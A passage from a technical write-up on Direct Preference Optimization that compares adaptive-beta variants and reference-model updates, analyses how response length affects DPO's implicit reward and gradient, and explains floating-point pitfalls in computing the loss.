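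The test needs no extra passes through either model, but it needs the reference model's logits for the whole vocabulary. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens and two bytes per logit, storing them takes about 256 megabytes per 1,000 tokens of text, so developers will usually have to keep the reference model running during training.

ε-DPO and β-DPO make opposite choices. β-DPO raises beta when margins are large, to restrain the policy on easy pairs. Lee and colleagues found that their test tends to raise beta when margins are small, which strengthens the gradient on pairs the policy finds confusing. Each team emphasises a different effect of beta, and both report better results than DPO, so the benchmark scores can't settle which explanation is right.

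### A larger coefficient for the preferred response

AdaDPO (Chen, Ciobanu and colleagues, 2026) uses two coefficients within each pair. Chen and colleagues consider how DPO's loss changes with the probabilities $P_w$ and $P_l$ of the preferred and rejected responses. Since the derivative of $\log P$ is $1/P$, the slopes are proportional to $\beta/P_w$ and $\beta/P_l$. If the policy gives the preferred response a probability of 0.10 and the rejected one 0.02, the slope for the preferred response is a fifth of the slope for the rejected one. They argue that DPO therefore learns mainly to suppress bad answers.

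To balance the slopes, AdaDPO keeps $\beta$ for the rejected response and multiplies the preferred response's log-ratio by

$$\beta_w=\beta\,\min\big(e^{\Delta},\,2\big)$$

The exponential turns the difference between the two log-ratios into a ratio of probabilities, each measured relative to the reference model. The code treats $\beta_w$ as a constant when computing gradients, because differentiating through it would upset the balance. In the example, with equal reference probabilities, $e^\Delta$ is 5 and the ceiling reduces it to 2, so the slope for the preferred response is still only two-fifths of the slope for the rejected one.

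On long responses, small differences per token add up to a large margin, so the plain form will often reach its ceiling, which takes effect at a margin of only 0.69 nats. Chen and colleagues found that this form trained less stably on long responses, so in their main experiments they divide each log-ratio by its response's length before taking the exponential. Suppose the preferred response has 200 tokens and a log-ratio of −10, and the rejected one has 400 tokens and a log-ratio of −60. The margin of 50 would hit the ceiling, but the averages of −0.05 and −0.15 per token give a multiplier of $e^{0.1}$, or 1.11. They use these averages only to compute the coefficient, which still multiplies the summed log-ratios.

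Two problems weaken the case for balance. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that DPO already gives the two log-probabilities gradients of equal size, so AdaDPO introduces an imbalance in those gradients to correct one elsewhere. Unequal coefficients also break DPO's derivation, in which the term $\beta\log Z(x)$ cancels because both responses share a beta. With different coefficients, $(\beta_w-\beta)\log Z(x)$ would remain.

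Chen and colleagues compared AdaDPO with DPO at 16 combinations of four learning rates and four betas, using Llama-3-8B-Instruct and UltraFeedback. On AlpacaEval 2 with length correction, AdaDPO's best run won 48.3% of comparisons and DPO's best won 46.4%. AdaDPO did better in 13 of the 16 settings, which is stronger evidence than the gap between the best runs, although all the runs share one model, one dataset and one set of test questions. Without the length correction, AdaDPO did better in only nine settings. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult technical questions, DPO won 42.9% and AdaDPO 41.5%, with overlapping confidence intervals.

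The paper describes performance as robust for ceilings from 1.5 to 2.5. But in its test at a beta of 0.01, the length-corrected win rate fell from 44.2% at a ceiling of 2 to 40.5% at 2.5 and 34.9% at 10, so developers should tune the ceiling.

### Beta as a random variable

Imai, Heydari and colleagues (2026), in *MixDPO*, replace the single beta with a probability distribution, because people differ in how strongly they hold their preferences. The loss averages the predicted preference over that distribution before taking the logarithm:

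$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\,\mathbb{E}_{\beta\sim p(\beta)}\big[\sigma(\beta\Delta)\big]$$

Training adjusts the distribution of beta together with the policy. For a log-normal distribution, the method estimates the average from 16 random values of beta per update. For a gamma distribution, the average has an exact formula, which the code approximates with a series of 1,000 terms.

For example, suppose beta is 0.02 or 0.18 with equal probability, for an average of 0.1. At a margin of 50, the loss is about 3.4 times as steep as with a fixed beta of 0.1, so a pair that the policy already separates well has more influence on training. At a margin of −50, the loss is about a seventh as steep, so a pair that contradicts the policy has much less influence. This can help when annotators disagree, but it does not restrain drift.

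Learning the distribution also doesn't make beta a KL coefficient. If every margin is positive, larger betas reduce the loss even if the policy doesn't change. Imai and colleagues distinguish their method from PPO's adaptive penalty, which regulates optimisation and does not model people's choices.

The MixDPO paper reports a gain over DPO of 11.2 points in aggregate performance for Pythia-2.8B, with the largest improvements on datasets whose preferences vary most. The comparison used DPO only at a beta of 0.1, with 425 test examples per dataset, so part of the gain might come from a better average beta.

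### A moving reference model

Trust-region DPO (TR-DPO) keeps beta fixed and updates the reference model. *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2024) tests two kinds of update. A hard update copies the policy's weights into the reference model every $\tau$ steps. A soft update moves the reference model's weights a fraction $\alpha$ of the way toward the policy's at every step.

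They motivate this by noting that the curvature of DPO's loss approaches zero as margins grow. They suggest that if the preferred responses have started to lose probability, the flat loss makes the decline hard to reverse. A hard update resets every margin to zero and every pair's weight to one half.

Resetting the reference also lets the policy move further from the original SFT model. If the policy reached its optimum before each hard update, each stage would multiply the reference probabilities by another factor of $e^{r/\beta}$. After $k$ stages the policy would be proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{kr/\beta}$, which is the optimum for a beta $k$ times smaller. Real stages stop well short of the optimum, so the effect is similar but weaker. Soft updates allow even more drift, because with $\alpha$ at 0.6 and a policy moving steadily, the reference model trails the policy by less than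 one step's movement.

Gorbatovski and colleagues regard greater distance from the SFT model as acceptable if quality improves. In a small artificial task that Rafailov and colleagues had used to study DPO, TR-DPO reduced the probability of sequences outside the dataset, whereas ordinary DPO increased it. With Pythia-2.8B on HH-RLHF, TR-DPO received higher GPT-4 ratings than DPO at the same large KL from the SFT model. Lee and colleagues, using Gemma 2 2B and a different judge, found that TR-DPO drifted further than DPO and performed worse than ε-DPO at the same KL. Whether the extra KL from a moving reference improves quality enough to justify it seems to depend on the setup.

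TR-DPO also loses one of DPO's economies, since the reference model's log-probabilities change during the run and developers can't compute them all in advance.

### Reported gains and the tuning of plain DPO

Lee and colleagues collected results for several of these methods with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, taking the figures for β-DPO and TR-DPO from the original papers. The table shows win rates in percent.

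| Method | AlpacaEval 2, length-corrected | AlpacaEval 2, raw | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 40.3 | 37.9 | 32.6 |
| β-DPO | 43.4 | 38.2 | not reported |
| TR-DPO, hard updates | 42.8 | 47.2 | 32.4 |
| TR-DPO, soft updates | 43.5 | 46.8 | 34.7 |
| ε-DPO | 46.4 | 44.9 | 36.7 |

ε-DPO leads on two of the three measures, but plain DPO may do better than its row suggests. In Chen and colleagues' comparison, the best of 16 ordinary DPO runs also reached 46.4% on length-corrected AlpacaEval 2, with a fixed beta. The two experiments are not identical: the untrained model scored 26.0% in one and 28.5% in the other. Still, a sweep of beta and the learning rate may account for much of what these methods appear to gain by adapting.

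### Why most of these methods are not KL controllers

PPO's controller compares a measured KL with a target. β-DPO, ε-DPO, AdaDPO and MixDPO have no target KL and set their coefficients using only the responses in the training pairs. In the earlier example with three responses, two policies had the same margin of 4.6 but KLs of 0.62 and 3.27 nats. If each response were a single token, all four methods would set the same coefficients for both. TR-DPO follows a schedule and uses no measurements.

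HyPO, the hybrid method of Song and colleagues, comes closest to PPO because it penalises the KL on responses from the current policy. It also did better than DPO on AlpacaEval 2 after training on UltraFeedback. However, it is more like PPO with a constant KL coefficient than PPO with a controller that adjusts the coefficient during training.

An adaptive KL coefficient does not have to aim at a KL target. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (2026) trains a model on a reward derived from how reinforcement learning changed another model. It adjusts the KL coefficient according to the sign of that reward and contrasts this with the standard controller.

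### What a KL target would require

DPO's beta is an inverse temperature as well as a KL coefficient, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) also notes, so changing it midway through training changes both the optimum and the size of the updates. This complicates the obvious way to control the KL, which is to measure it on fresh samples and raise beta whenever the KL is too high.

If 80% of people prefer the same response in a pair, doubling beta from 0.1 to 0.2 lowers the optimal margin $\Delta$ from 13.9 to 6.9. A policy at a margin of 10 was being trained to increase it, and after the change is trained to reduce it. But if all the labels in the dataset agree, the loss keeps increasing the margin at any beta. In that case, doubling beta raises the size of the gradient with respect to the margin from 0.038 to 0.054 at a margin of 5, and lowers it from 0.012 to 0.004 at a margin of 20.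 A small increase in beta strengthens this gradient for every pair with $\beta\Delta$ below about 1.28, so a controller that raises beta early in a run could make the KL grow faster.

AdamW does not remove this problem. It cancels a constant factor in the gradient, but its running averages need time to adjust when the factor changes. With a common setting, the average of squared gradients reflects roughly the last 1,000 steps, which is longer than many DPO runs. Kruzhilov's rescaled loss avoids the jump in the size of the first updates, but the optimum still moves.

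A cleaner design leaves DPO's beta alone and adapts a separate coefficient $\lambda$ on a KL penalty:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}+\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

Raising $\lambda$ strengthens the pull toward the reference model whatever the margins are. The loop would need these parts:

- **Fresh responses.** The sampling procedure for estimating drift already supplies these.
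- **A correct gradient.** If the code simply differentiates the average log-ratio of the sampled responses, the expected gradient is zero, because the probabilities of all responses must still sum to 1. It should instead multiply each response's log-ratio, held constant, by the gradient of its log-probability.
- **A target.** Earlier runs can supply one, such as the KL at which ratings of the responses peaked.
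- **A damped update rule.** *Pixelis* offers a template from outside DPO. It smooths the measured KL with a moving average that gives 90% of the weight to the past, caps the accumulated error, and keeps the coefficient between 0.001 and 100. For the first 100 steps, it also ignores how fast the error is changing.

The main obstacle is the controller's speed. The *Pixelis* settings are meant to reach the target within 200 steps, but one epoch of UltraFeedback with batches of 128 pairs lasts only about 470. If a developer measured the KL every 50 steps, the controller would update $\lambda$ nine times, and the 2019 rule, which limits each update to 2%, could change it by at most 20% in total. Larger corrections would make the loop more sensitive to sampling noise. Measuring the KL on 256 responses at every step would avoid that, but the policy would have to generate as many responses as it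 trains on.

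## How response length enters DPO's reward and gradient

DPO's loss adds up log-ratios over every token, so its implicit reward grows with response length. This can almost remove some long pairs from training and give others nearly full weight. The other common complaint about DPO, that long responses distort or destabilise training, is therefore partly right. But the more extreme claim that long responses make the gradient explode comes from a mistake about which quantities training changes.

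### The margin as a difference of two sums

For the token at position $t$ of a response, let $d_t$ be its log-probability under the policy minus its log-probability under the reference model, given the same prompt and the same earlier tokens. A response's log-ratio is the sum of these token shifts, so the margin is

$$\Delta=\sum_{t=1}^{T_w}d_t^{\,w}-\sum_{t=1}^{T_l}d_t^{\,l}$$

Here $T_w$ and $T_l$ are the numbers of tokens in the preferred and rejected responses. In *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2024) base their criticism of DPO on this form of the margin.

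If the two responses begin with the same words, those words cancel, because the same token after the same context has the same $d_t$. In a plain sum, the prompt cancels for the same reason. It matters only if the code averages over tokens, because the two sums then have different divisors. Roitman (2026) warns in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* that code that doesn't exclude the prompt will train the model on the prompt's likelihood, but this applies only when the code averages.

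How fast the log-ratio grows with length depends on whether the token shifts have the same sign. Suppose each $d_t$ is a constant shift $m$ plus random noise that is independent across tokens, with standard deviation $s$. Over $T$ tokens, the log-ratio then has mean $mT$ and standard deviation $s\sqrt{T}$. The table shows the implicit reward for $\beta = 0.1$, with $m = 0.02$ and $s = 0.3$ nats per token.

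| Tokens | Reward from the shift | Standard deviation from the noise |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.4 | 0.42 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 0.95 |
| 4,000 | 8 | 1.90 |

A shift of 0.02 nats makes each token only 2% more probable. Over 200 tokens, the total shift is about as large as the noise, but over 4,000 tokens it is four times as large as the noise. Real token shifts are not independent. For example, a policy that starts to use more bullet points changes the probabilities of many neighbouring tokens together. If the noise is the same for every token within a block of ten, its standard deviation over the whole response is about three times as large, but it still grows with the square root of length.

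Writing $m_w$ and $m_l$ for the average shifts in the two responses, $\bar m$ for the mean of the two and $\bar T$ for the mean length, the margin splits into two parts:

$$\Delta=\bar T\,(m_w-m_l)+\bar m\,(T_w-T_l)$$

The $m_w-m_l$ term reflects a difference in how the policy treats the two responses, magnified by their length. The $T_w-T_l$ term is present even if the policy has shifted the log-probability of every token in both responses by the same amount. *Limite 1B* (2026), a technical report on a language model, objects to the sum because, when two responses differ in length, part of the gap between their rewards reflects length rather than quality.

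DPO's optimum does not depend on length in this way. If 88% of people prefer one response, the optimal margin at a beta of 0.1 is 20 nats, whether the responses have 200 tokens or 4,000. If the whole margin comes from the preferred response, the log-probability of each token has to shift by an average of 0.1 nats at 200 tokens and 0.005 nats at 4,000. Length still matters during training because all tokens share the same parameters, so an update that slightly shifts every token's log-probability changes the total much more for a long response than for a short one.

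Response length also affects PPO, because its KL penalty sums the same token shifts as DPO's reward. Lu and colleagues consider the dependence on length unique to DPO because a separate reward model gives each response a single score, but that score doesn't include the KL penalty. At a beta of 0.1, a uniform shift of 0.02 nats per token lowers a PPO policy's reward by 0.4 units on a 200-token response and by 8 units on a 4,000-token one. PPO subtracts this sum from the reward model's score, whereas DPO uses the sum as the reward.

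### Log-ratios on long reasoning text

In *LaSeR*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) plotted the running total of the log-ratio, token by token, for 32 solutions to one problem from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B, a reasoning model, wrote the solutions. They used Qwen2.5-7B-Base as the reference model and left out beta. The total rose with the number of tokens in every solution, and longer solutions tended to finish higher. Since wrong solutions to reasoning problems are usually longer than correct ones, Yang and colleagues conclude that the implicit reward is unreliable for ranking solutions.

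The log-ratio sum rises partly because the policy wrote the text itself. When a policy samples its own next token, the expected value of $d_t$ is the KL divergence between the two models' next-token distributions, which is never negative. The sum of these terms therefore tends to rise for any policy that differs from its reference. The current policy did not write the responses in a DPO dataset, and their log-ratios often fall during training. The experiment also covers only one problem and a model trained by reinforcement learning. It supports the claim that small shifts accumulate over long text, but it does not show their direction in a DPO run.

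### When the longer response is preferred or rejected

If training has raised the log-probability of every token by 0.02 nats and beta is 0.1, the implicit reward is 8 for a 4,000-token response and 0.4 for a 200-token response in the same pair.

If people preferred the long response, $\beta\Delta$ is 7.6 and the pair's weight, $\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$, is 0.0005, so the pair barely influences training, even though the policy has learned nothing about what makes the long response better. If people rejected the long response, $\beta\Delta$ is −7.6 and the weight is 0.9995, which is about 2,000 times as large and close to the maximum of 1. The update then lowers the log-probability of 4,000 tokens and raises that of 200.

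When the common shift is −0.02 nats instead, the two cases swap. With either shift, the pair with the large weight pushes against the shift, so the loss tends to correct a uniform drift. This correction needs enough pairs of both kinds. If the preferred response is longer in nearly every pair, a uniform upward shift lowers the loss on most of the dataset, and few pairs oppose it.

Lu and colleagues argue that when the preferred response is much longer, DPO overestimates its reward and the pair contributes more to the gradient. *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (2026) cites a similar claim, that long responses receive more gradient updates. A long response does contribute more token terms, which can make its gradient larger early in training, when every pair has a weight near one half. But Lu and colleagues' argument is only partly right, because overestimating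 the preferred response's reward raises the margin, which reduces the weight on all of those terms.

Even when the two responses in a pair are equally long, longer pairs saturate at a smaller per-token difference. At a beta of 0.1, a pair's weight drops to 5% when the margin reaches about 29 nats. Two 200-token responses reach that margin when their average token shifts differ by 0.15 nats, but two 4,000-token responses need a difference of only 0.007. Lowering beta to 0.005 would make the long pair saturate at 0.15 nats per token, but the short pair would then be far from saturation at that difference. A dataset that mixes short chat answers with long reasoning therefore has no single beta that makes both saturate at the same per-token difference.

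Lu and colleagues tested how response length affects trained models. They drew two subsets of 27,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, one in which the preferred response was always longer and one in which it was always shorter. They trained Tulu 2 SFT, a 13-billion-parameter model, on each subset and on the full dataset. The table shows their results with ordinary DPO, including the score on IFEval, one of the five benchmarks in the average.

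| Training data | Average of five benchmarks | IFEval |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 49.7 | 37.2 |
| Preferred response always longer | 51.0 | 37.9 |
| Preferred response always shorter | 40.6 | 6.0 |
| Full dataset | 52.0 | 43.8 |

The pairs alone don't explain the collapse, although selecting them by length could also have selected worse data. When Lu and colleagues trained on the same shorter-preferred pairs with a loss that samples the same number of tokens from both responses, the average was 49.7.

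The formula for the margin suggests one possible explanation. When every preferred response is the shorter one, $T_w-T_l$ is negative, so a uniform downward shift increases the margin. The policy can then lower its loss by making all such text less probable, including the preferred responses. When every preferred response is the longer one, a uniform upward shift increases the margin, but there is much less room for it because a token's probability cannot exceed 1. A token to which the reference model gives a probability of 0.9 can gain at most 0.11 nats, but it can lose any amount. If this explanation is correct, a training log should show the log-probabilities of both responses falling together on the shorter-preferred subset.

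### Raw log-probabilities and the reference model

Another explanation of DPO's sensitivity to length starts from the fact that longer responses have lower log-probabilities. *On the Step Length Confounding in LLM Reasoning Data Selection* (Wang, Miao et al., 2026) gives examples from reasoning text scored by Qwen3-4B-Base. The token log-probabilities in an 8-token step average −2.15, for a total of about −17. Those in a 67-token step average −0.41, for a total of about −27. The longer step is less probable as a whole even though its tokens are, on average, much easier to predict.

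Roitman infers that DPO's loss can be biased toward shorter responses when the preferred response is much longer. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Bai and colleagues, 2024) starts from the same fact and concludes that DPO favours longer responses. Neither conclusion follows from that fact, because DPO subtracts the reference model's log-probability from the policy's.

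When training starts, the policy and the reference model are identical, so every response has a log-ratio of zero, whatever its length. A 4,000-token response that averages −0.41 per token has a log-probability of −1,640 under both models, and a 200-token response with the same average has −82 under both. The low log-probabilities of the rare words that open many reasoning steps, near −6 in the examples from Wang and colleagues, also cancel. Only changes in log-probability since the start of training affect the margin. Raw log-probabilities do matter in methods without a reference model, such as SimPO.

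Liu and colleagues support their conclusion by differentiating the loss with respect to each response's probability. As in the argument for AdaDPO, the slope is steeper for the less probable response. Longer responses are usually less probable, so they infer that DPO concentrates on long responses and that the parameters change faster when responses are long. For the 4,000-token response above, dividing by its probability multiplies the slope by $e^{1640}$, or about $10^{712}$. If that factor reached the parameters, training on such a response would fail at the first step.

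It does not reach them. Training changes the model's parameters, and a response's probability responds to a parameter change in proportion to that probability: $\nabla\pi(y)=\pi(y)\,\nabla\log\pi(y)$. A response with a tiny probability has an enormous slope but can move only by a tiny amount. By the chain rule, the two factors cancel exactly:

$$\nabla\mathcal{L}=-\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta)\,\big[\nabla\log\pi(y_w)-\nabla\log\pi(y_l)\big]$$

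Both responses have the same weight, whatever their probabilities.

However, Liu and colleagues are right that DPO tends to make a model's answers longer. On Arena-Hard, it increased the average length of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's answers from 470 to 560 tokens. *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) sampled 256 answers from each of several DPO models, trained on Anthropic's dialogues or on Reddit summaries at betas of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.05. On average, the models' answers were significantly longer than both the preferred and the rejected answers in the data, and a smaller beta gave longer answers. A preference for longer answers in the labels and the way the loss adds up tokens can both contribute to the extra length, and we cannot separate the two causes by measuring the length of the trained model's answers.

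### A bound on the gradient

The cancellation removes the exponential factor but leaves the question of how large $\nabla\log\pi(y)$ can become for a long response. The answer starts with a single token. Language models convert their logits into probabilities with the softmax function. For the token $y$ that actually appears, the derivative of $\log p_y$ is $1-p_y$ with respect to its own logit and $-p_v$ with respect to the logit of any other token $v$. The squared length of this vector of derivatives is

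$$(1-p_y)^2+\sum_{v\ne y}p_v^2\;\le\;(1-p_y)^2+\Big(\sum_{v\ne y}p_v\Big)^2=2(1-p_y)^2$$

The inequality holds because the sum of the squares of non-negative numbers is never more than the square of their sum. The length of the vector is therefore at most $\sqrt2\,(1-p_y)$, which is below $\sqrt2 \approx 1.41$ however improbable the token is. For a token with a probability of 0.9, the length is at most about 0.14.

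DPO multiplies each of these vectors by $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$, a factor that Roitman notes is the same for every token in both responses. It can never exceed beta. The network then converts the logit gradients into parameter gradients. Let $J$ be the largest factor by which it can magnify a logit gradient at any position. Adding up the worst case over all tokens gives

$$\|\nabla\mathcal{L}\|\;\le\;\sqrt2\,\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta)\,J\,(T_w+T_l)\;\le\;\sqrt2\,\beta\,J\,(T_w+T_l)$$

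So for a given state of the model, a pair's gradient grows at most in proportion to its total number of tokens. The next table shows the tighter of the two limits for four pairs, with a beta of 0.1, a uniform shift of 0.02 nats per token and $J$ set to 1.

| Preferred tokens | Rejected tokens | Weight | Largest possible gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 200 | 0.5 | 28 |
| 4,000 | 4,000 | 0.5 | 566 |
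| 4,000 | 200 | 0.0005 | 0.3 |
| 200 | 4,000 | 0.9995 | 594 |

The pair with the long preferred response has the smallest limit of the four. It has more than ten times as many tokens as the pair of short responses, but its low weight more than offsets its length. The pair with the long rejected response has the largest limit.

The bound rules out a gradient that grows exponentially with length, but it does not guarantee a stable run. $J$ depends on the parameters and can rise during training, as it can in any fine-tuning. The derivation also assumes exact arithmetic, so it does not cover rounding or overflow in low-precision code.

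Real gradients should also be well below the limit. Language models predict many tokens with high confidence, and these tokens contribute little to the gradient. The gradients of different tokens often point in different directions, and if the directions were unrelated, their sum would grow only with the square root of length. When the preferred and rejected responses share a style or vocabulary, their gradients partly cancel.

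### Long pairs in a batch

Linear growth is enough to cause trouble when a batch mixes short and long pairs. DPO averages the loss over pairs, giving each pair equal weight, but longer pairs still contribute more to the gradient. For example, a batch of 64 pairs might contain 63 with 400 tokens each and one with 8,000. Early in training, all their weights are near one half. If the gradients of different pairs point in unrelated directions, their squared norms add up.

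If a pair's gradient grows in proportion to its length, the long pair's gradient is 20 times as large as each of the others and makes up 400/463, or 86%, of the batch gradient's squared norm. If it grows with the square root of length, the share is 20/83, or 24%. The long pair is less than 2% of the batch. AdamW doesn't correct this imbalance, because it rescales the batch's gradient only after the pairs' gradients have been combined.

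Most training code also clips gradients. If the batch gradient $g$ is longer than a threshold $c$, the code shortens it to that length and keeps its direction:

$$g\leftarrow g\cdot\min\left(1,\frac{c}{\|g\|}\right)$$

Suppose the clipping threshold is 1 and an ordinary batch of short pairs has a gradient norm of 0.8. With linear growth, replacing one short pair with the long one raises the norm to 2.15, so clipping divides the gradient by 2.15. The 63 short pairs then contribute less than half as much as usual, while the long pair still accounts for 86% of the squared norm. With square-root growth, the norm rises only to 0.91 and no clipping occurs.

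Clipping therefore prevents an oversized step but does not restore the balance between pairs. The risk is greatest when a long rejected response has a weight near one, especially if the label is wrong. A single mislabeled pair can then determine the direction of the batch's update and reduce what the model learns from the other pairs.

Whether real runs are closer to linear or square-root growth is an empirical question. Liu and colleagues argue from derivatives, and Lu and colleagues rely mainly on implicit rewards and benchmark scores, neither of which measures the size of the gradient. A developer can measure it on a saved checkpoint without continuing the training:

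1. Sort held-out pairs by total length into groups, for example under 500 tokens, 500 to 2,000, and over 2,000, and draw about 50 pairs from each.
2. Run each pair as a batch of one with dropout switched off, and record the length of the gradient before clipping, the number of tokens in each response and the weight $\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$.
3. Divide each gradient's length by $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$. This removes the effect of saturation and leaves the length of $\nabla\log\pi(y_w)-\nabla\log\pi(y_l)$.
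4. Plot the result against the total number of tokens, with both axes logarithmic. A slope near 1 means linear growth, and a slope near one half means square-root growth.

The undivided gradients show which pairs dominate at that checkpoint. Plotting pairs with a longer preferred response separately from those with a longer rejected one is useful, because an average over both can hide the difference in their weights. During training, the developer can also log the length of the longest response in each batch and whether clipping occurred. If clipping happens mostly in batches with one very long pair, lowering the learning rate would slow learning from every pair without correcting the imbalance.

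## Computing the loss without overflow or rounding error

The bound on DPO's gradient assumes exact arithmetic, but computers store numbers with limited range and precision. Both limits matter more for long responses because their log-probabilities are large sums. Standard DPO code avoids the most obvious failures, in which the loss becomes infinite or undefined. Rounding errors in the summed log-probabilities are harder to notice because training continues and the numbers look plausible.

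### Number formats

A floating-point number has an exponent, which determines its range, and a fraction, which determines its precision. Language model training mostly uses 32-bit numbers, float16 (the ordinary 16-bit format) and bfloat16, a 16-bit format with almost the range of 32-bit numbers but far fewer digits. The table also includes 64-bit numbers for comparison.

| Format | Largest value | Smallest positive value | Spacing near 1 | Spacing near 1,500 |
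|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64-bit | $1.8\times10^{308}$ | $4.9\times10^{-324}$ | $2\times10^{-16}$ | $2\times10^{-13}$ |
| 32-bit | $3.4\times10^{38}$ | $1.4\times10^{-45}$ | 0.0000001 | 0.0001 |
| float16 | 65,504 | $6\times10^{-8}$ | 0.001 | 1 |
| bfloat16 | $3.4\times10^{38}$ | $9\times10^{-41}$ | 0.008 | 8 |

Float16 fails mainly because its range is small, and bfloat16 because its spacing, the gap between neighbouring values it can represent, is wide. Spacing grows with the size of the number. Dirhoussi, Gallouédec and colleagues (2026), in *Defeating the trainer-generator precision mismatch in TRL*, give bfloat16's spacing near $x$ as $2^{\lfloor\log_2|x|\rfloor-7}$. Since 1,500 lies between $2^{10}$ and $2^{11}$, the spacing there is $2^3$, or 8.

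Training code usually mixes number formats. PyTorch's *Automatic Mixed Precision package* (2025) describes autocast, which runs matrix multiplications in a 16-bit format for speed and uses 32-bit numbers for operations that need more range. With float16, developers normally add a gradient scaler, which multiplies the loss by a large number so that small gradients do not round to zero. Bfloat16 usually doesn't need the scaler because it has a wider range than float16.

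### Why the code stays in logarithms

A 2,000-token response with an average log-probability of −1 nat per token has a probability of $e^{-2000}$, or about $10^{-869}$. This is too small for a 64-bit floating-point number, so it underflows to zero. At the same average, underflow occurs after about 745 tokens in 64-bit and about 103 in 32-bit. The reference model's probability would underflow too, so the ratio of the two would be zero divided by zero, which gives NaN ("not a number").

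The code therefore has to get from the model's logits to log-probabilities without passing through probabilities. With $f_v$ for the logit of token $v$ and $m$ for the largest logit, the safe formula is

$$\log p_y=f_y-m-\log\sum_v e^{f_v-m}$$

*The LogSumExp trick* (parsiad.ca) explains that subtracting the maximum logit from every logit leaves no positive exponents, so the exponentials cannot overflow. Without the subtraction, exponentiating a logit of 89 would overflow in float32, as would a logit of 12 in float16.

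Computing the softmax and then taking its logarithm is unsafe even after subtracting the largest logit. If one token's logit is 120 below the largest, its probability underflows to zero in 32-bit floating point and the logarithm returns minus infinity, when the correct answer is about −120. In float16, a gap of 18 is enough to cause this. PyTorch combines the two steps in log_softmax and describes doing them separately as slower and "numerically unstable", as quoted in the forum thread *Is log_softmax + NLLLoss == CrossEntropyLoss?*.

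The number format still matters with the combined formula. According to a comment in the code of verl, a library for training language models with reinforcement learning, subtracting the log of the summed exponentials from a logit is unstable in bfloat16. Near 20, bfloat16 values are 0.125 apart. If a token's logit is 20 and the log-sum is 20.05, both round to 20, and the log-probability becomes 0 instead of −0.05. OLMo-core's *Source code for olmo_core.generate.utils* converts the logits to 32-bit before the log-softmax for each token. This prevents further rounding but cannot restore digits lost in computing the logits.

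### Rounding in the summed log-probabilities

Suppose the policy's log-probability for a response is −1,499 and the reference model's is −1,493. In bfloat16, both round to −1,496, so the log-ratio changes from −6 to 0. If the reference model's value is instead −1,501, it rounds to −1,504, and the log-ratio changes from 2 to 8. Converting the stored sums back to 32-bit does not undo the error.

Each stored sum can be wrong by up to 4 nats, or 0.4 in implicit reward at a beta of 0.1. The margin combines four such sums, so $\beta\Delta$ can be wrong by up to 1.6. A pair whose true margin is zero would then have a weight of 0.17 or 0.83 instead of 0.5. The error changes how much each pair counts, but the update still favours the preferred response over the rejected one.

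Adding up the tokens' log-probabilities in bfloat16 is much worse. Once a running total reaches −256, the spacing between representable values is 2, so adding −1 gives a result halfway between two of them. The standard rule rounds it back to −256, and the total for the 2,000-token response would stop there. PyTorch lists summation among the operations that autocast runs in 32-bit, which avoids this error as long as the code doesn't store the total in bfloat16 afterwards.

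The token log-probabilities also depend on the numerical format. Dirhoussi and colleagues ran Qwen3-0.6B, a small model, with the same weights in 32-bit and in bfloat16, and found that the log-probabilities differed by about 0.076 nats per token. Over 2,000 tokens, these errors add up to roughly 3.4 nats if their signs are random, and to 152 nats if they all have the same sign. If a DPO run computed the policy in one format and the reference model in the other, this difference would count as drift of the policy from the reference.

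In their GRPO experiments, such a mismatch between training and text generation prevented convergence on a simple task at a learning rate of $10^{-6}$. They trace the failure to PPO-style clipping, which DPO does not use, so their result is weak evidence about whether a DPO run would fail. The measured gap between formats is still relevant because it arises before the loss is computed.

Their account of weight updates applies more directly to DPO. AdamW typically changes a weight by about the learning rate at each step. At $10^{-6}$, a common rate for DPO, the step is too small to change any bfloat16 weight larger than about 0.0005, so many weights would never change. With 32-bit weights, small steps accumulate. According to Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer* documentation, TRL defaults to 32-bit weights with bfloat16 autocast when the developer supplies a model's name. A developer who loads the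 model separately may get bfloat16 weights instead, because the general loading function follows the model's configuration.

### The stable log-sigmoid

The last step computes $-\log\sigma(\beta\Delta)$. PyTorch's *LogSigmoid* defines the function as $\log\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$, but code that followed this formula literally would fail when $z=\beta\Delta$ is very negative. At $z=-100$, $e^{100}$ overflows in 32-bit, the fraction becomes zero and its logarithm is minus infinity. The loss is then infinite, and the gradient is usually NaN because the chain rule multiplies an infinite slope by zero. A stable version is

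$$\log\sigma(z)=\min(z,0)-\log\big(1+e^{-|z|}\big)$$

The exponent is never positive, so nothing overflows. At $z=-100$ the result is −100, and the gradient keeps its correct size.

With a beta of 0.1, the unstable version fails in float32 at a margin of about −890, which a healthy run is unlikely to reach. In float16 it fails at about −111. If training has raised every token's log-probability by 0.03 nats, a pair with a 4,000-token rejected response and a 200-token preferred one has a margin of −114, which is enough to cause the float16 failure.

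PyTorch's *Source code for torchtune.rlhf.loss.dpo* and the DPO code in Lambert's book both use PyTorch's log-sigmoid function without converting its inputs to 32-bit. PyTorch's autocast list doesn't include log-sigmoid, so the developer has to make sure the sums are already in 32-bit. AdaDPO needs similar care because it exponentiates a log-ratio. Chen and colleagues handle this by working in log space and capping the result.

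### A safe order of operations

A DPO implementation can avoid these faults by computing the loss in this order:

1. Run the policy and the reference model with the same autocast setting and the same kernels, the GPU routines that carry out each operation. Keep the trainable weights in 32-bit and switch dropout off.
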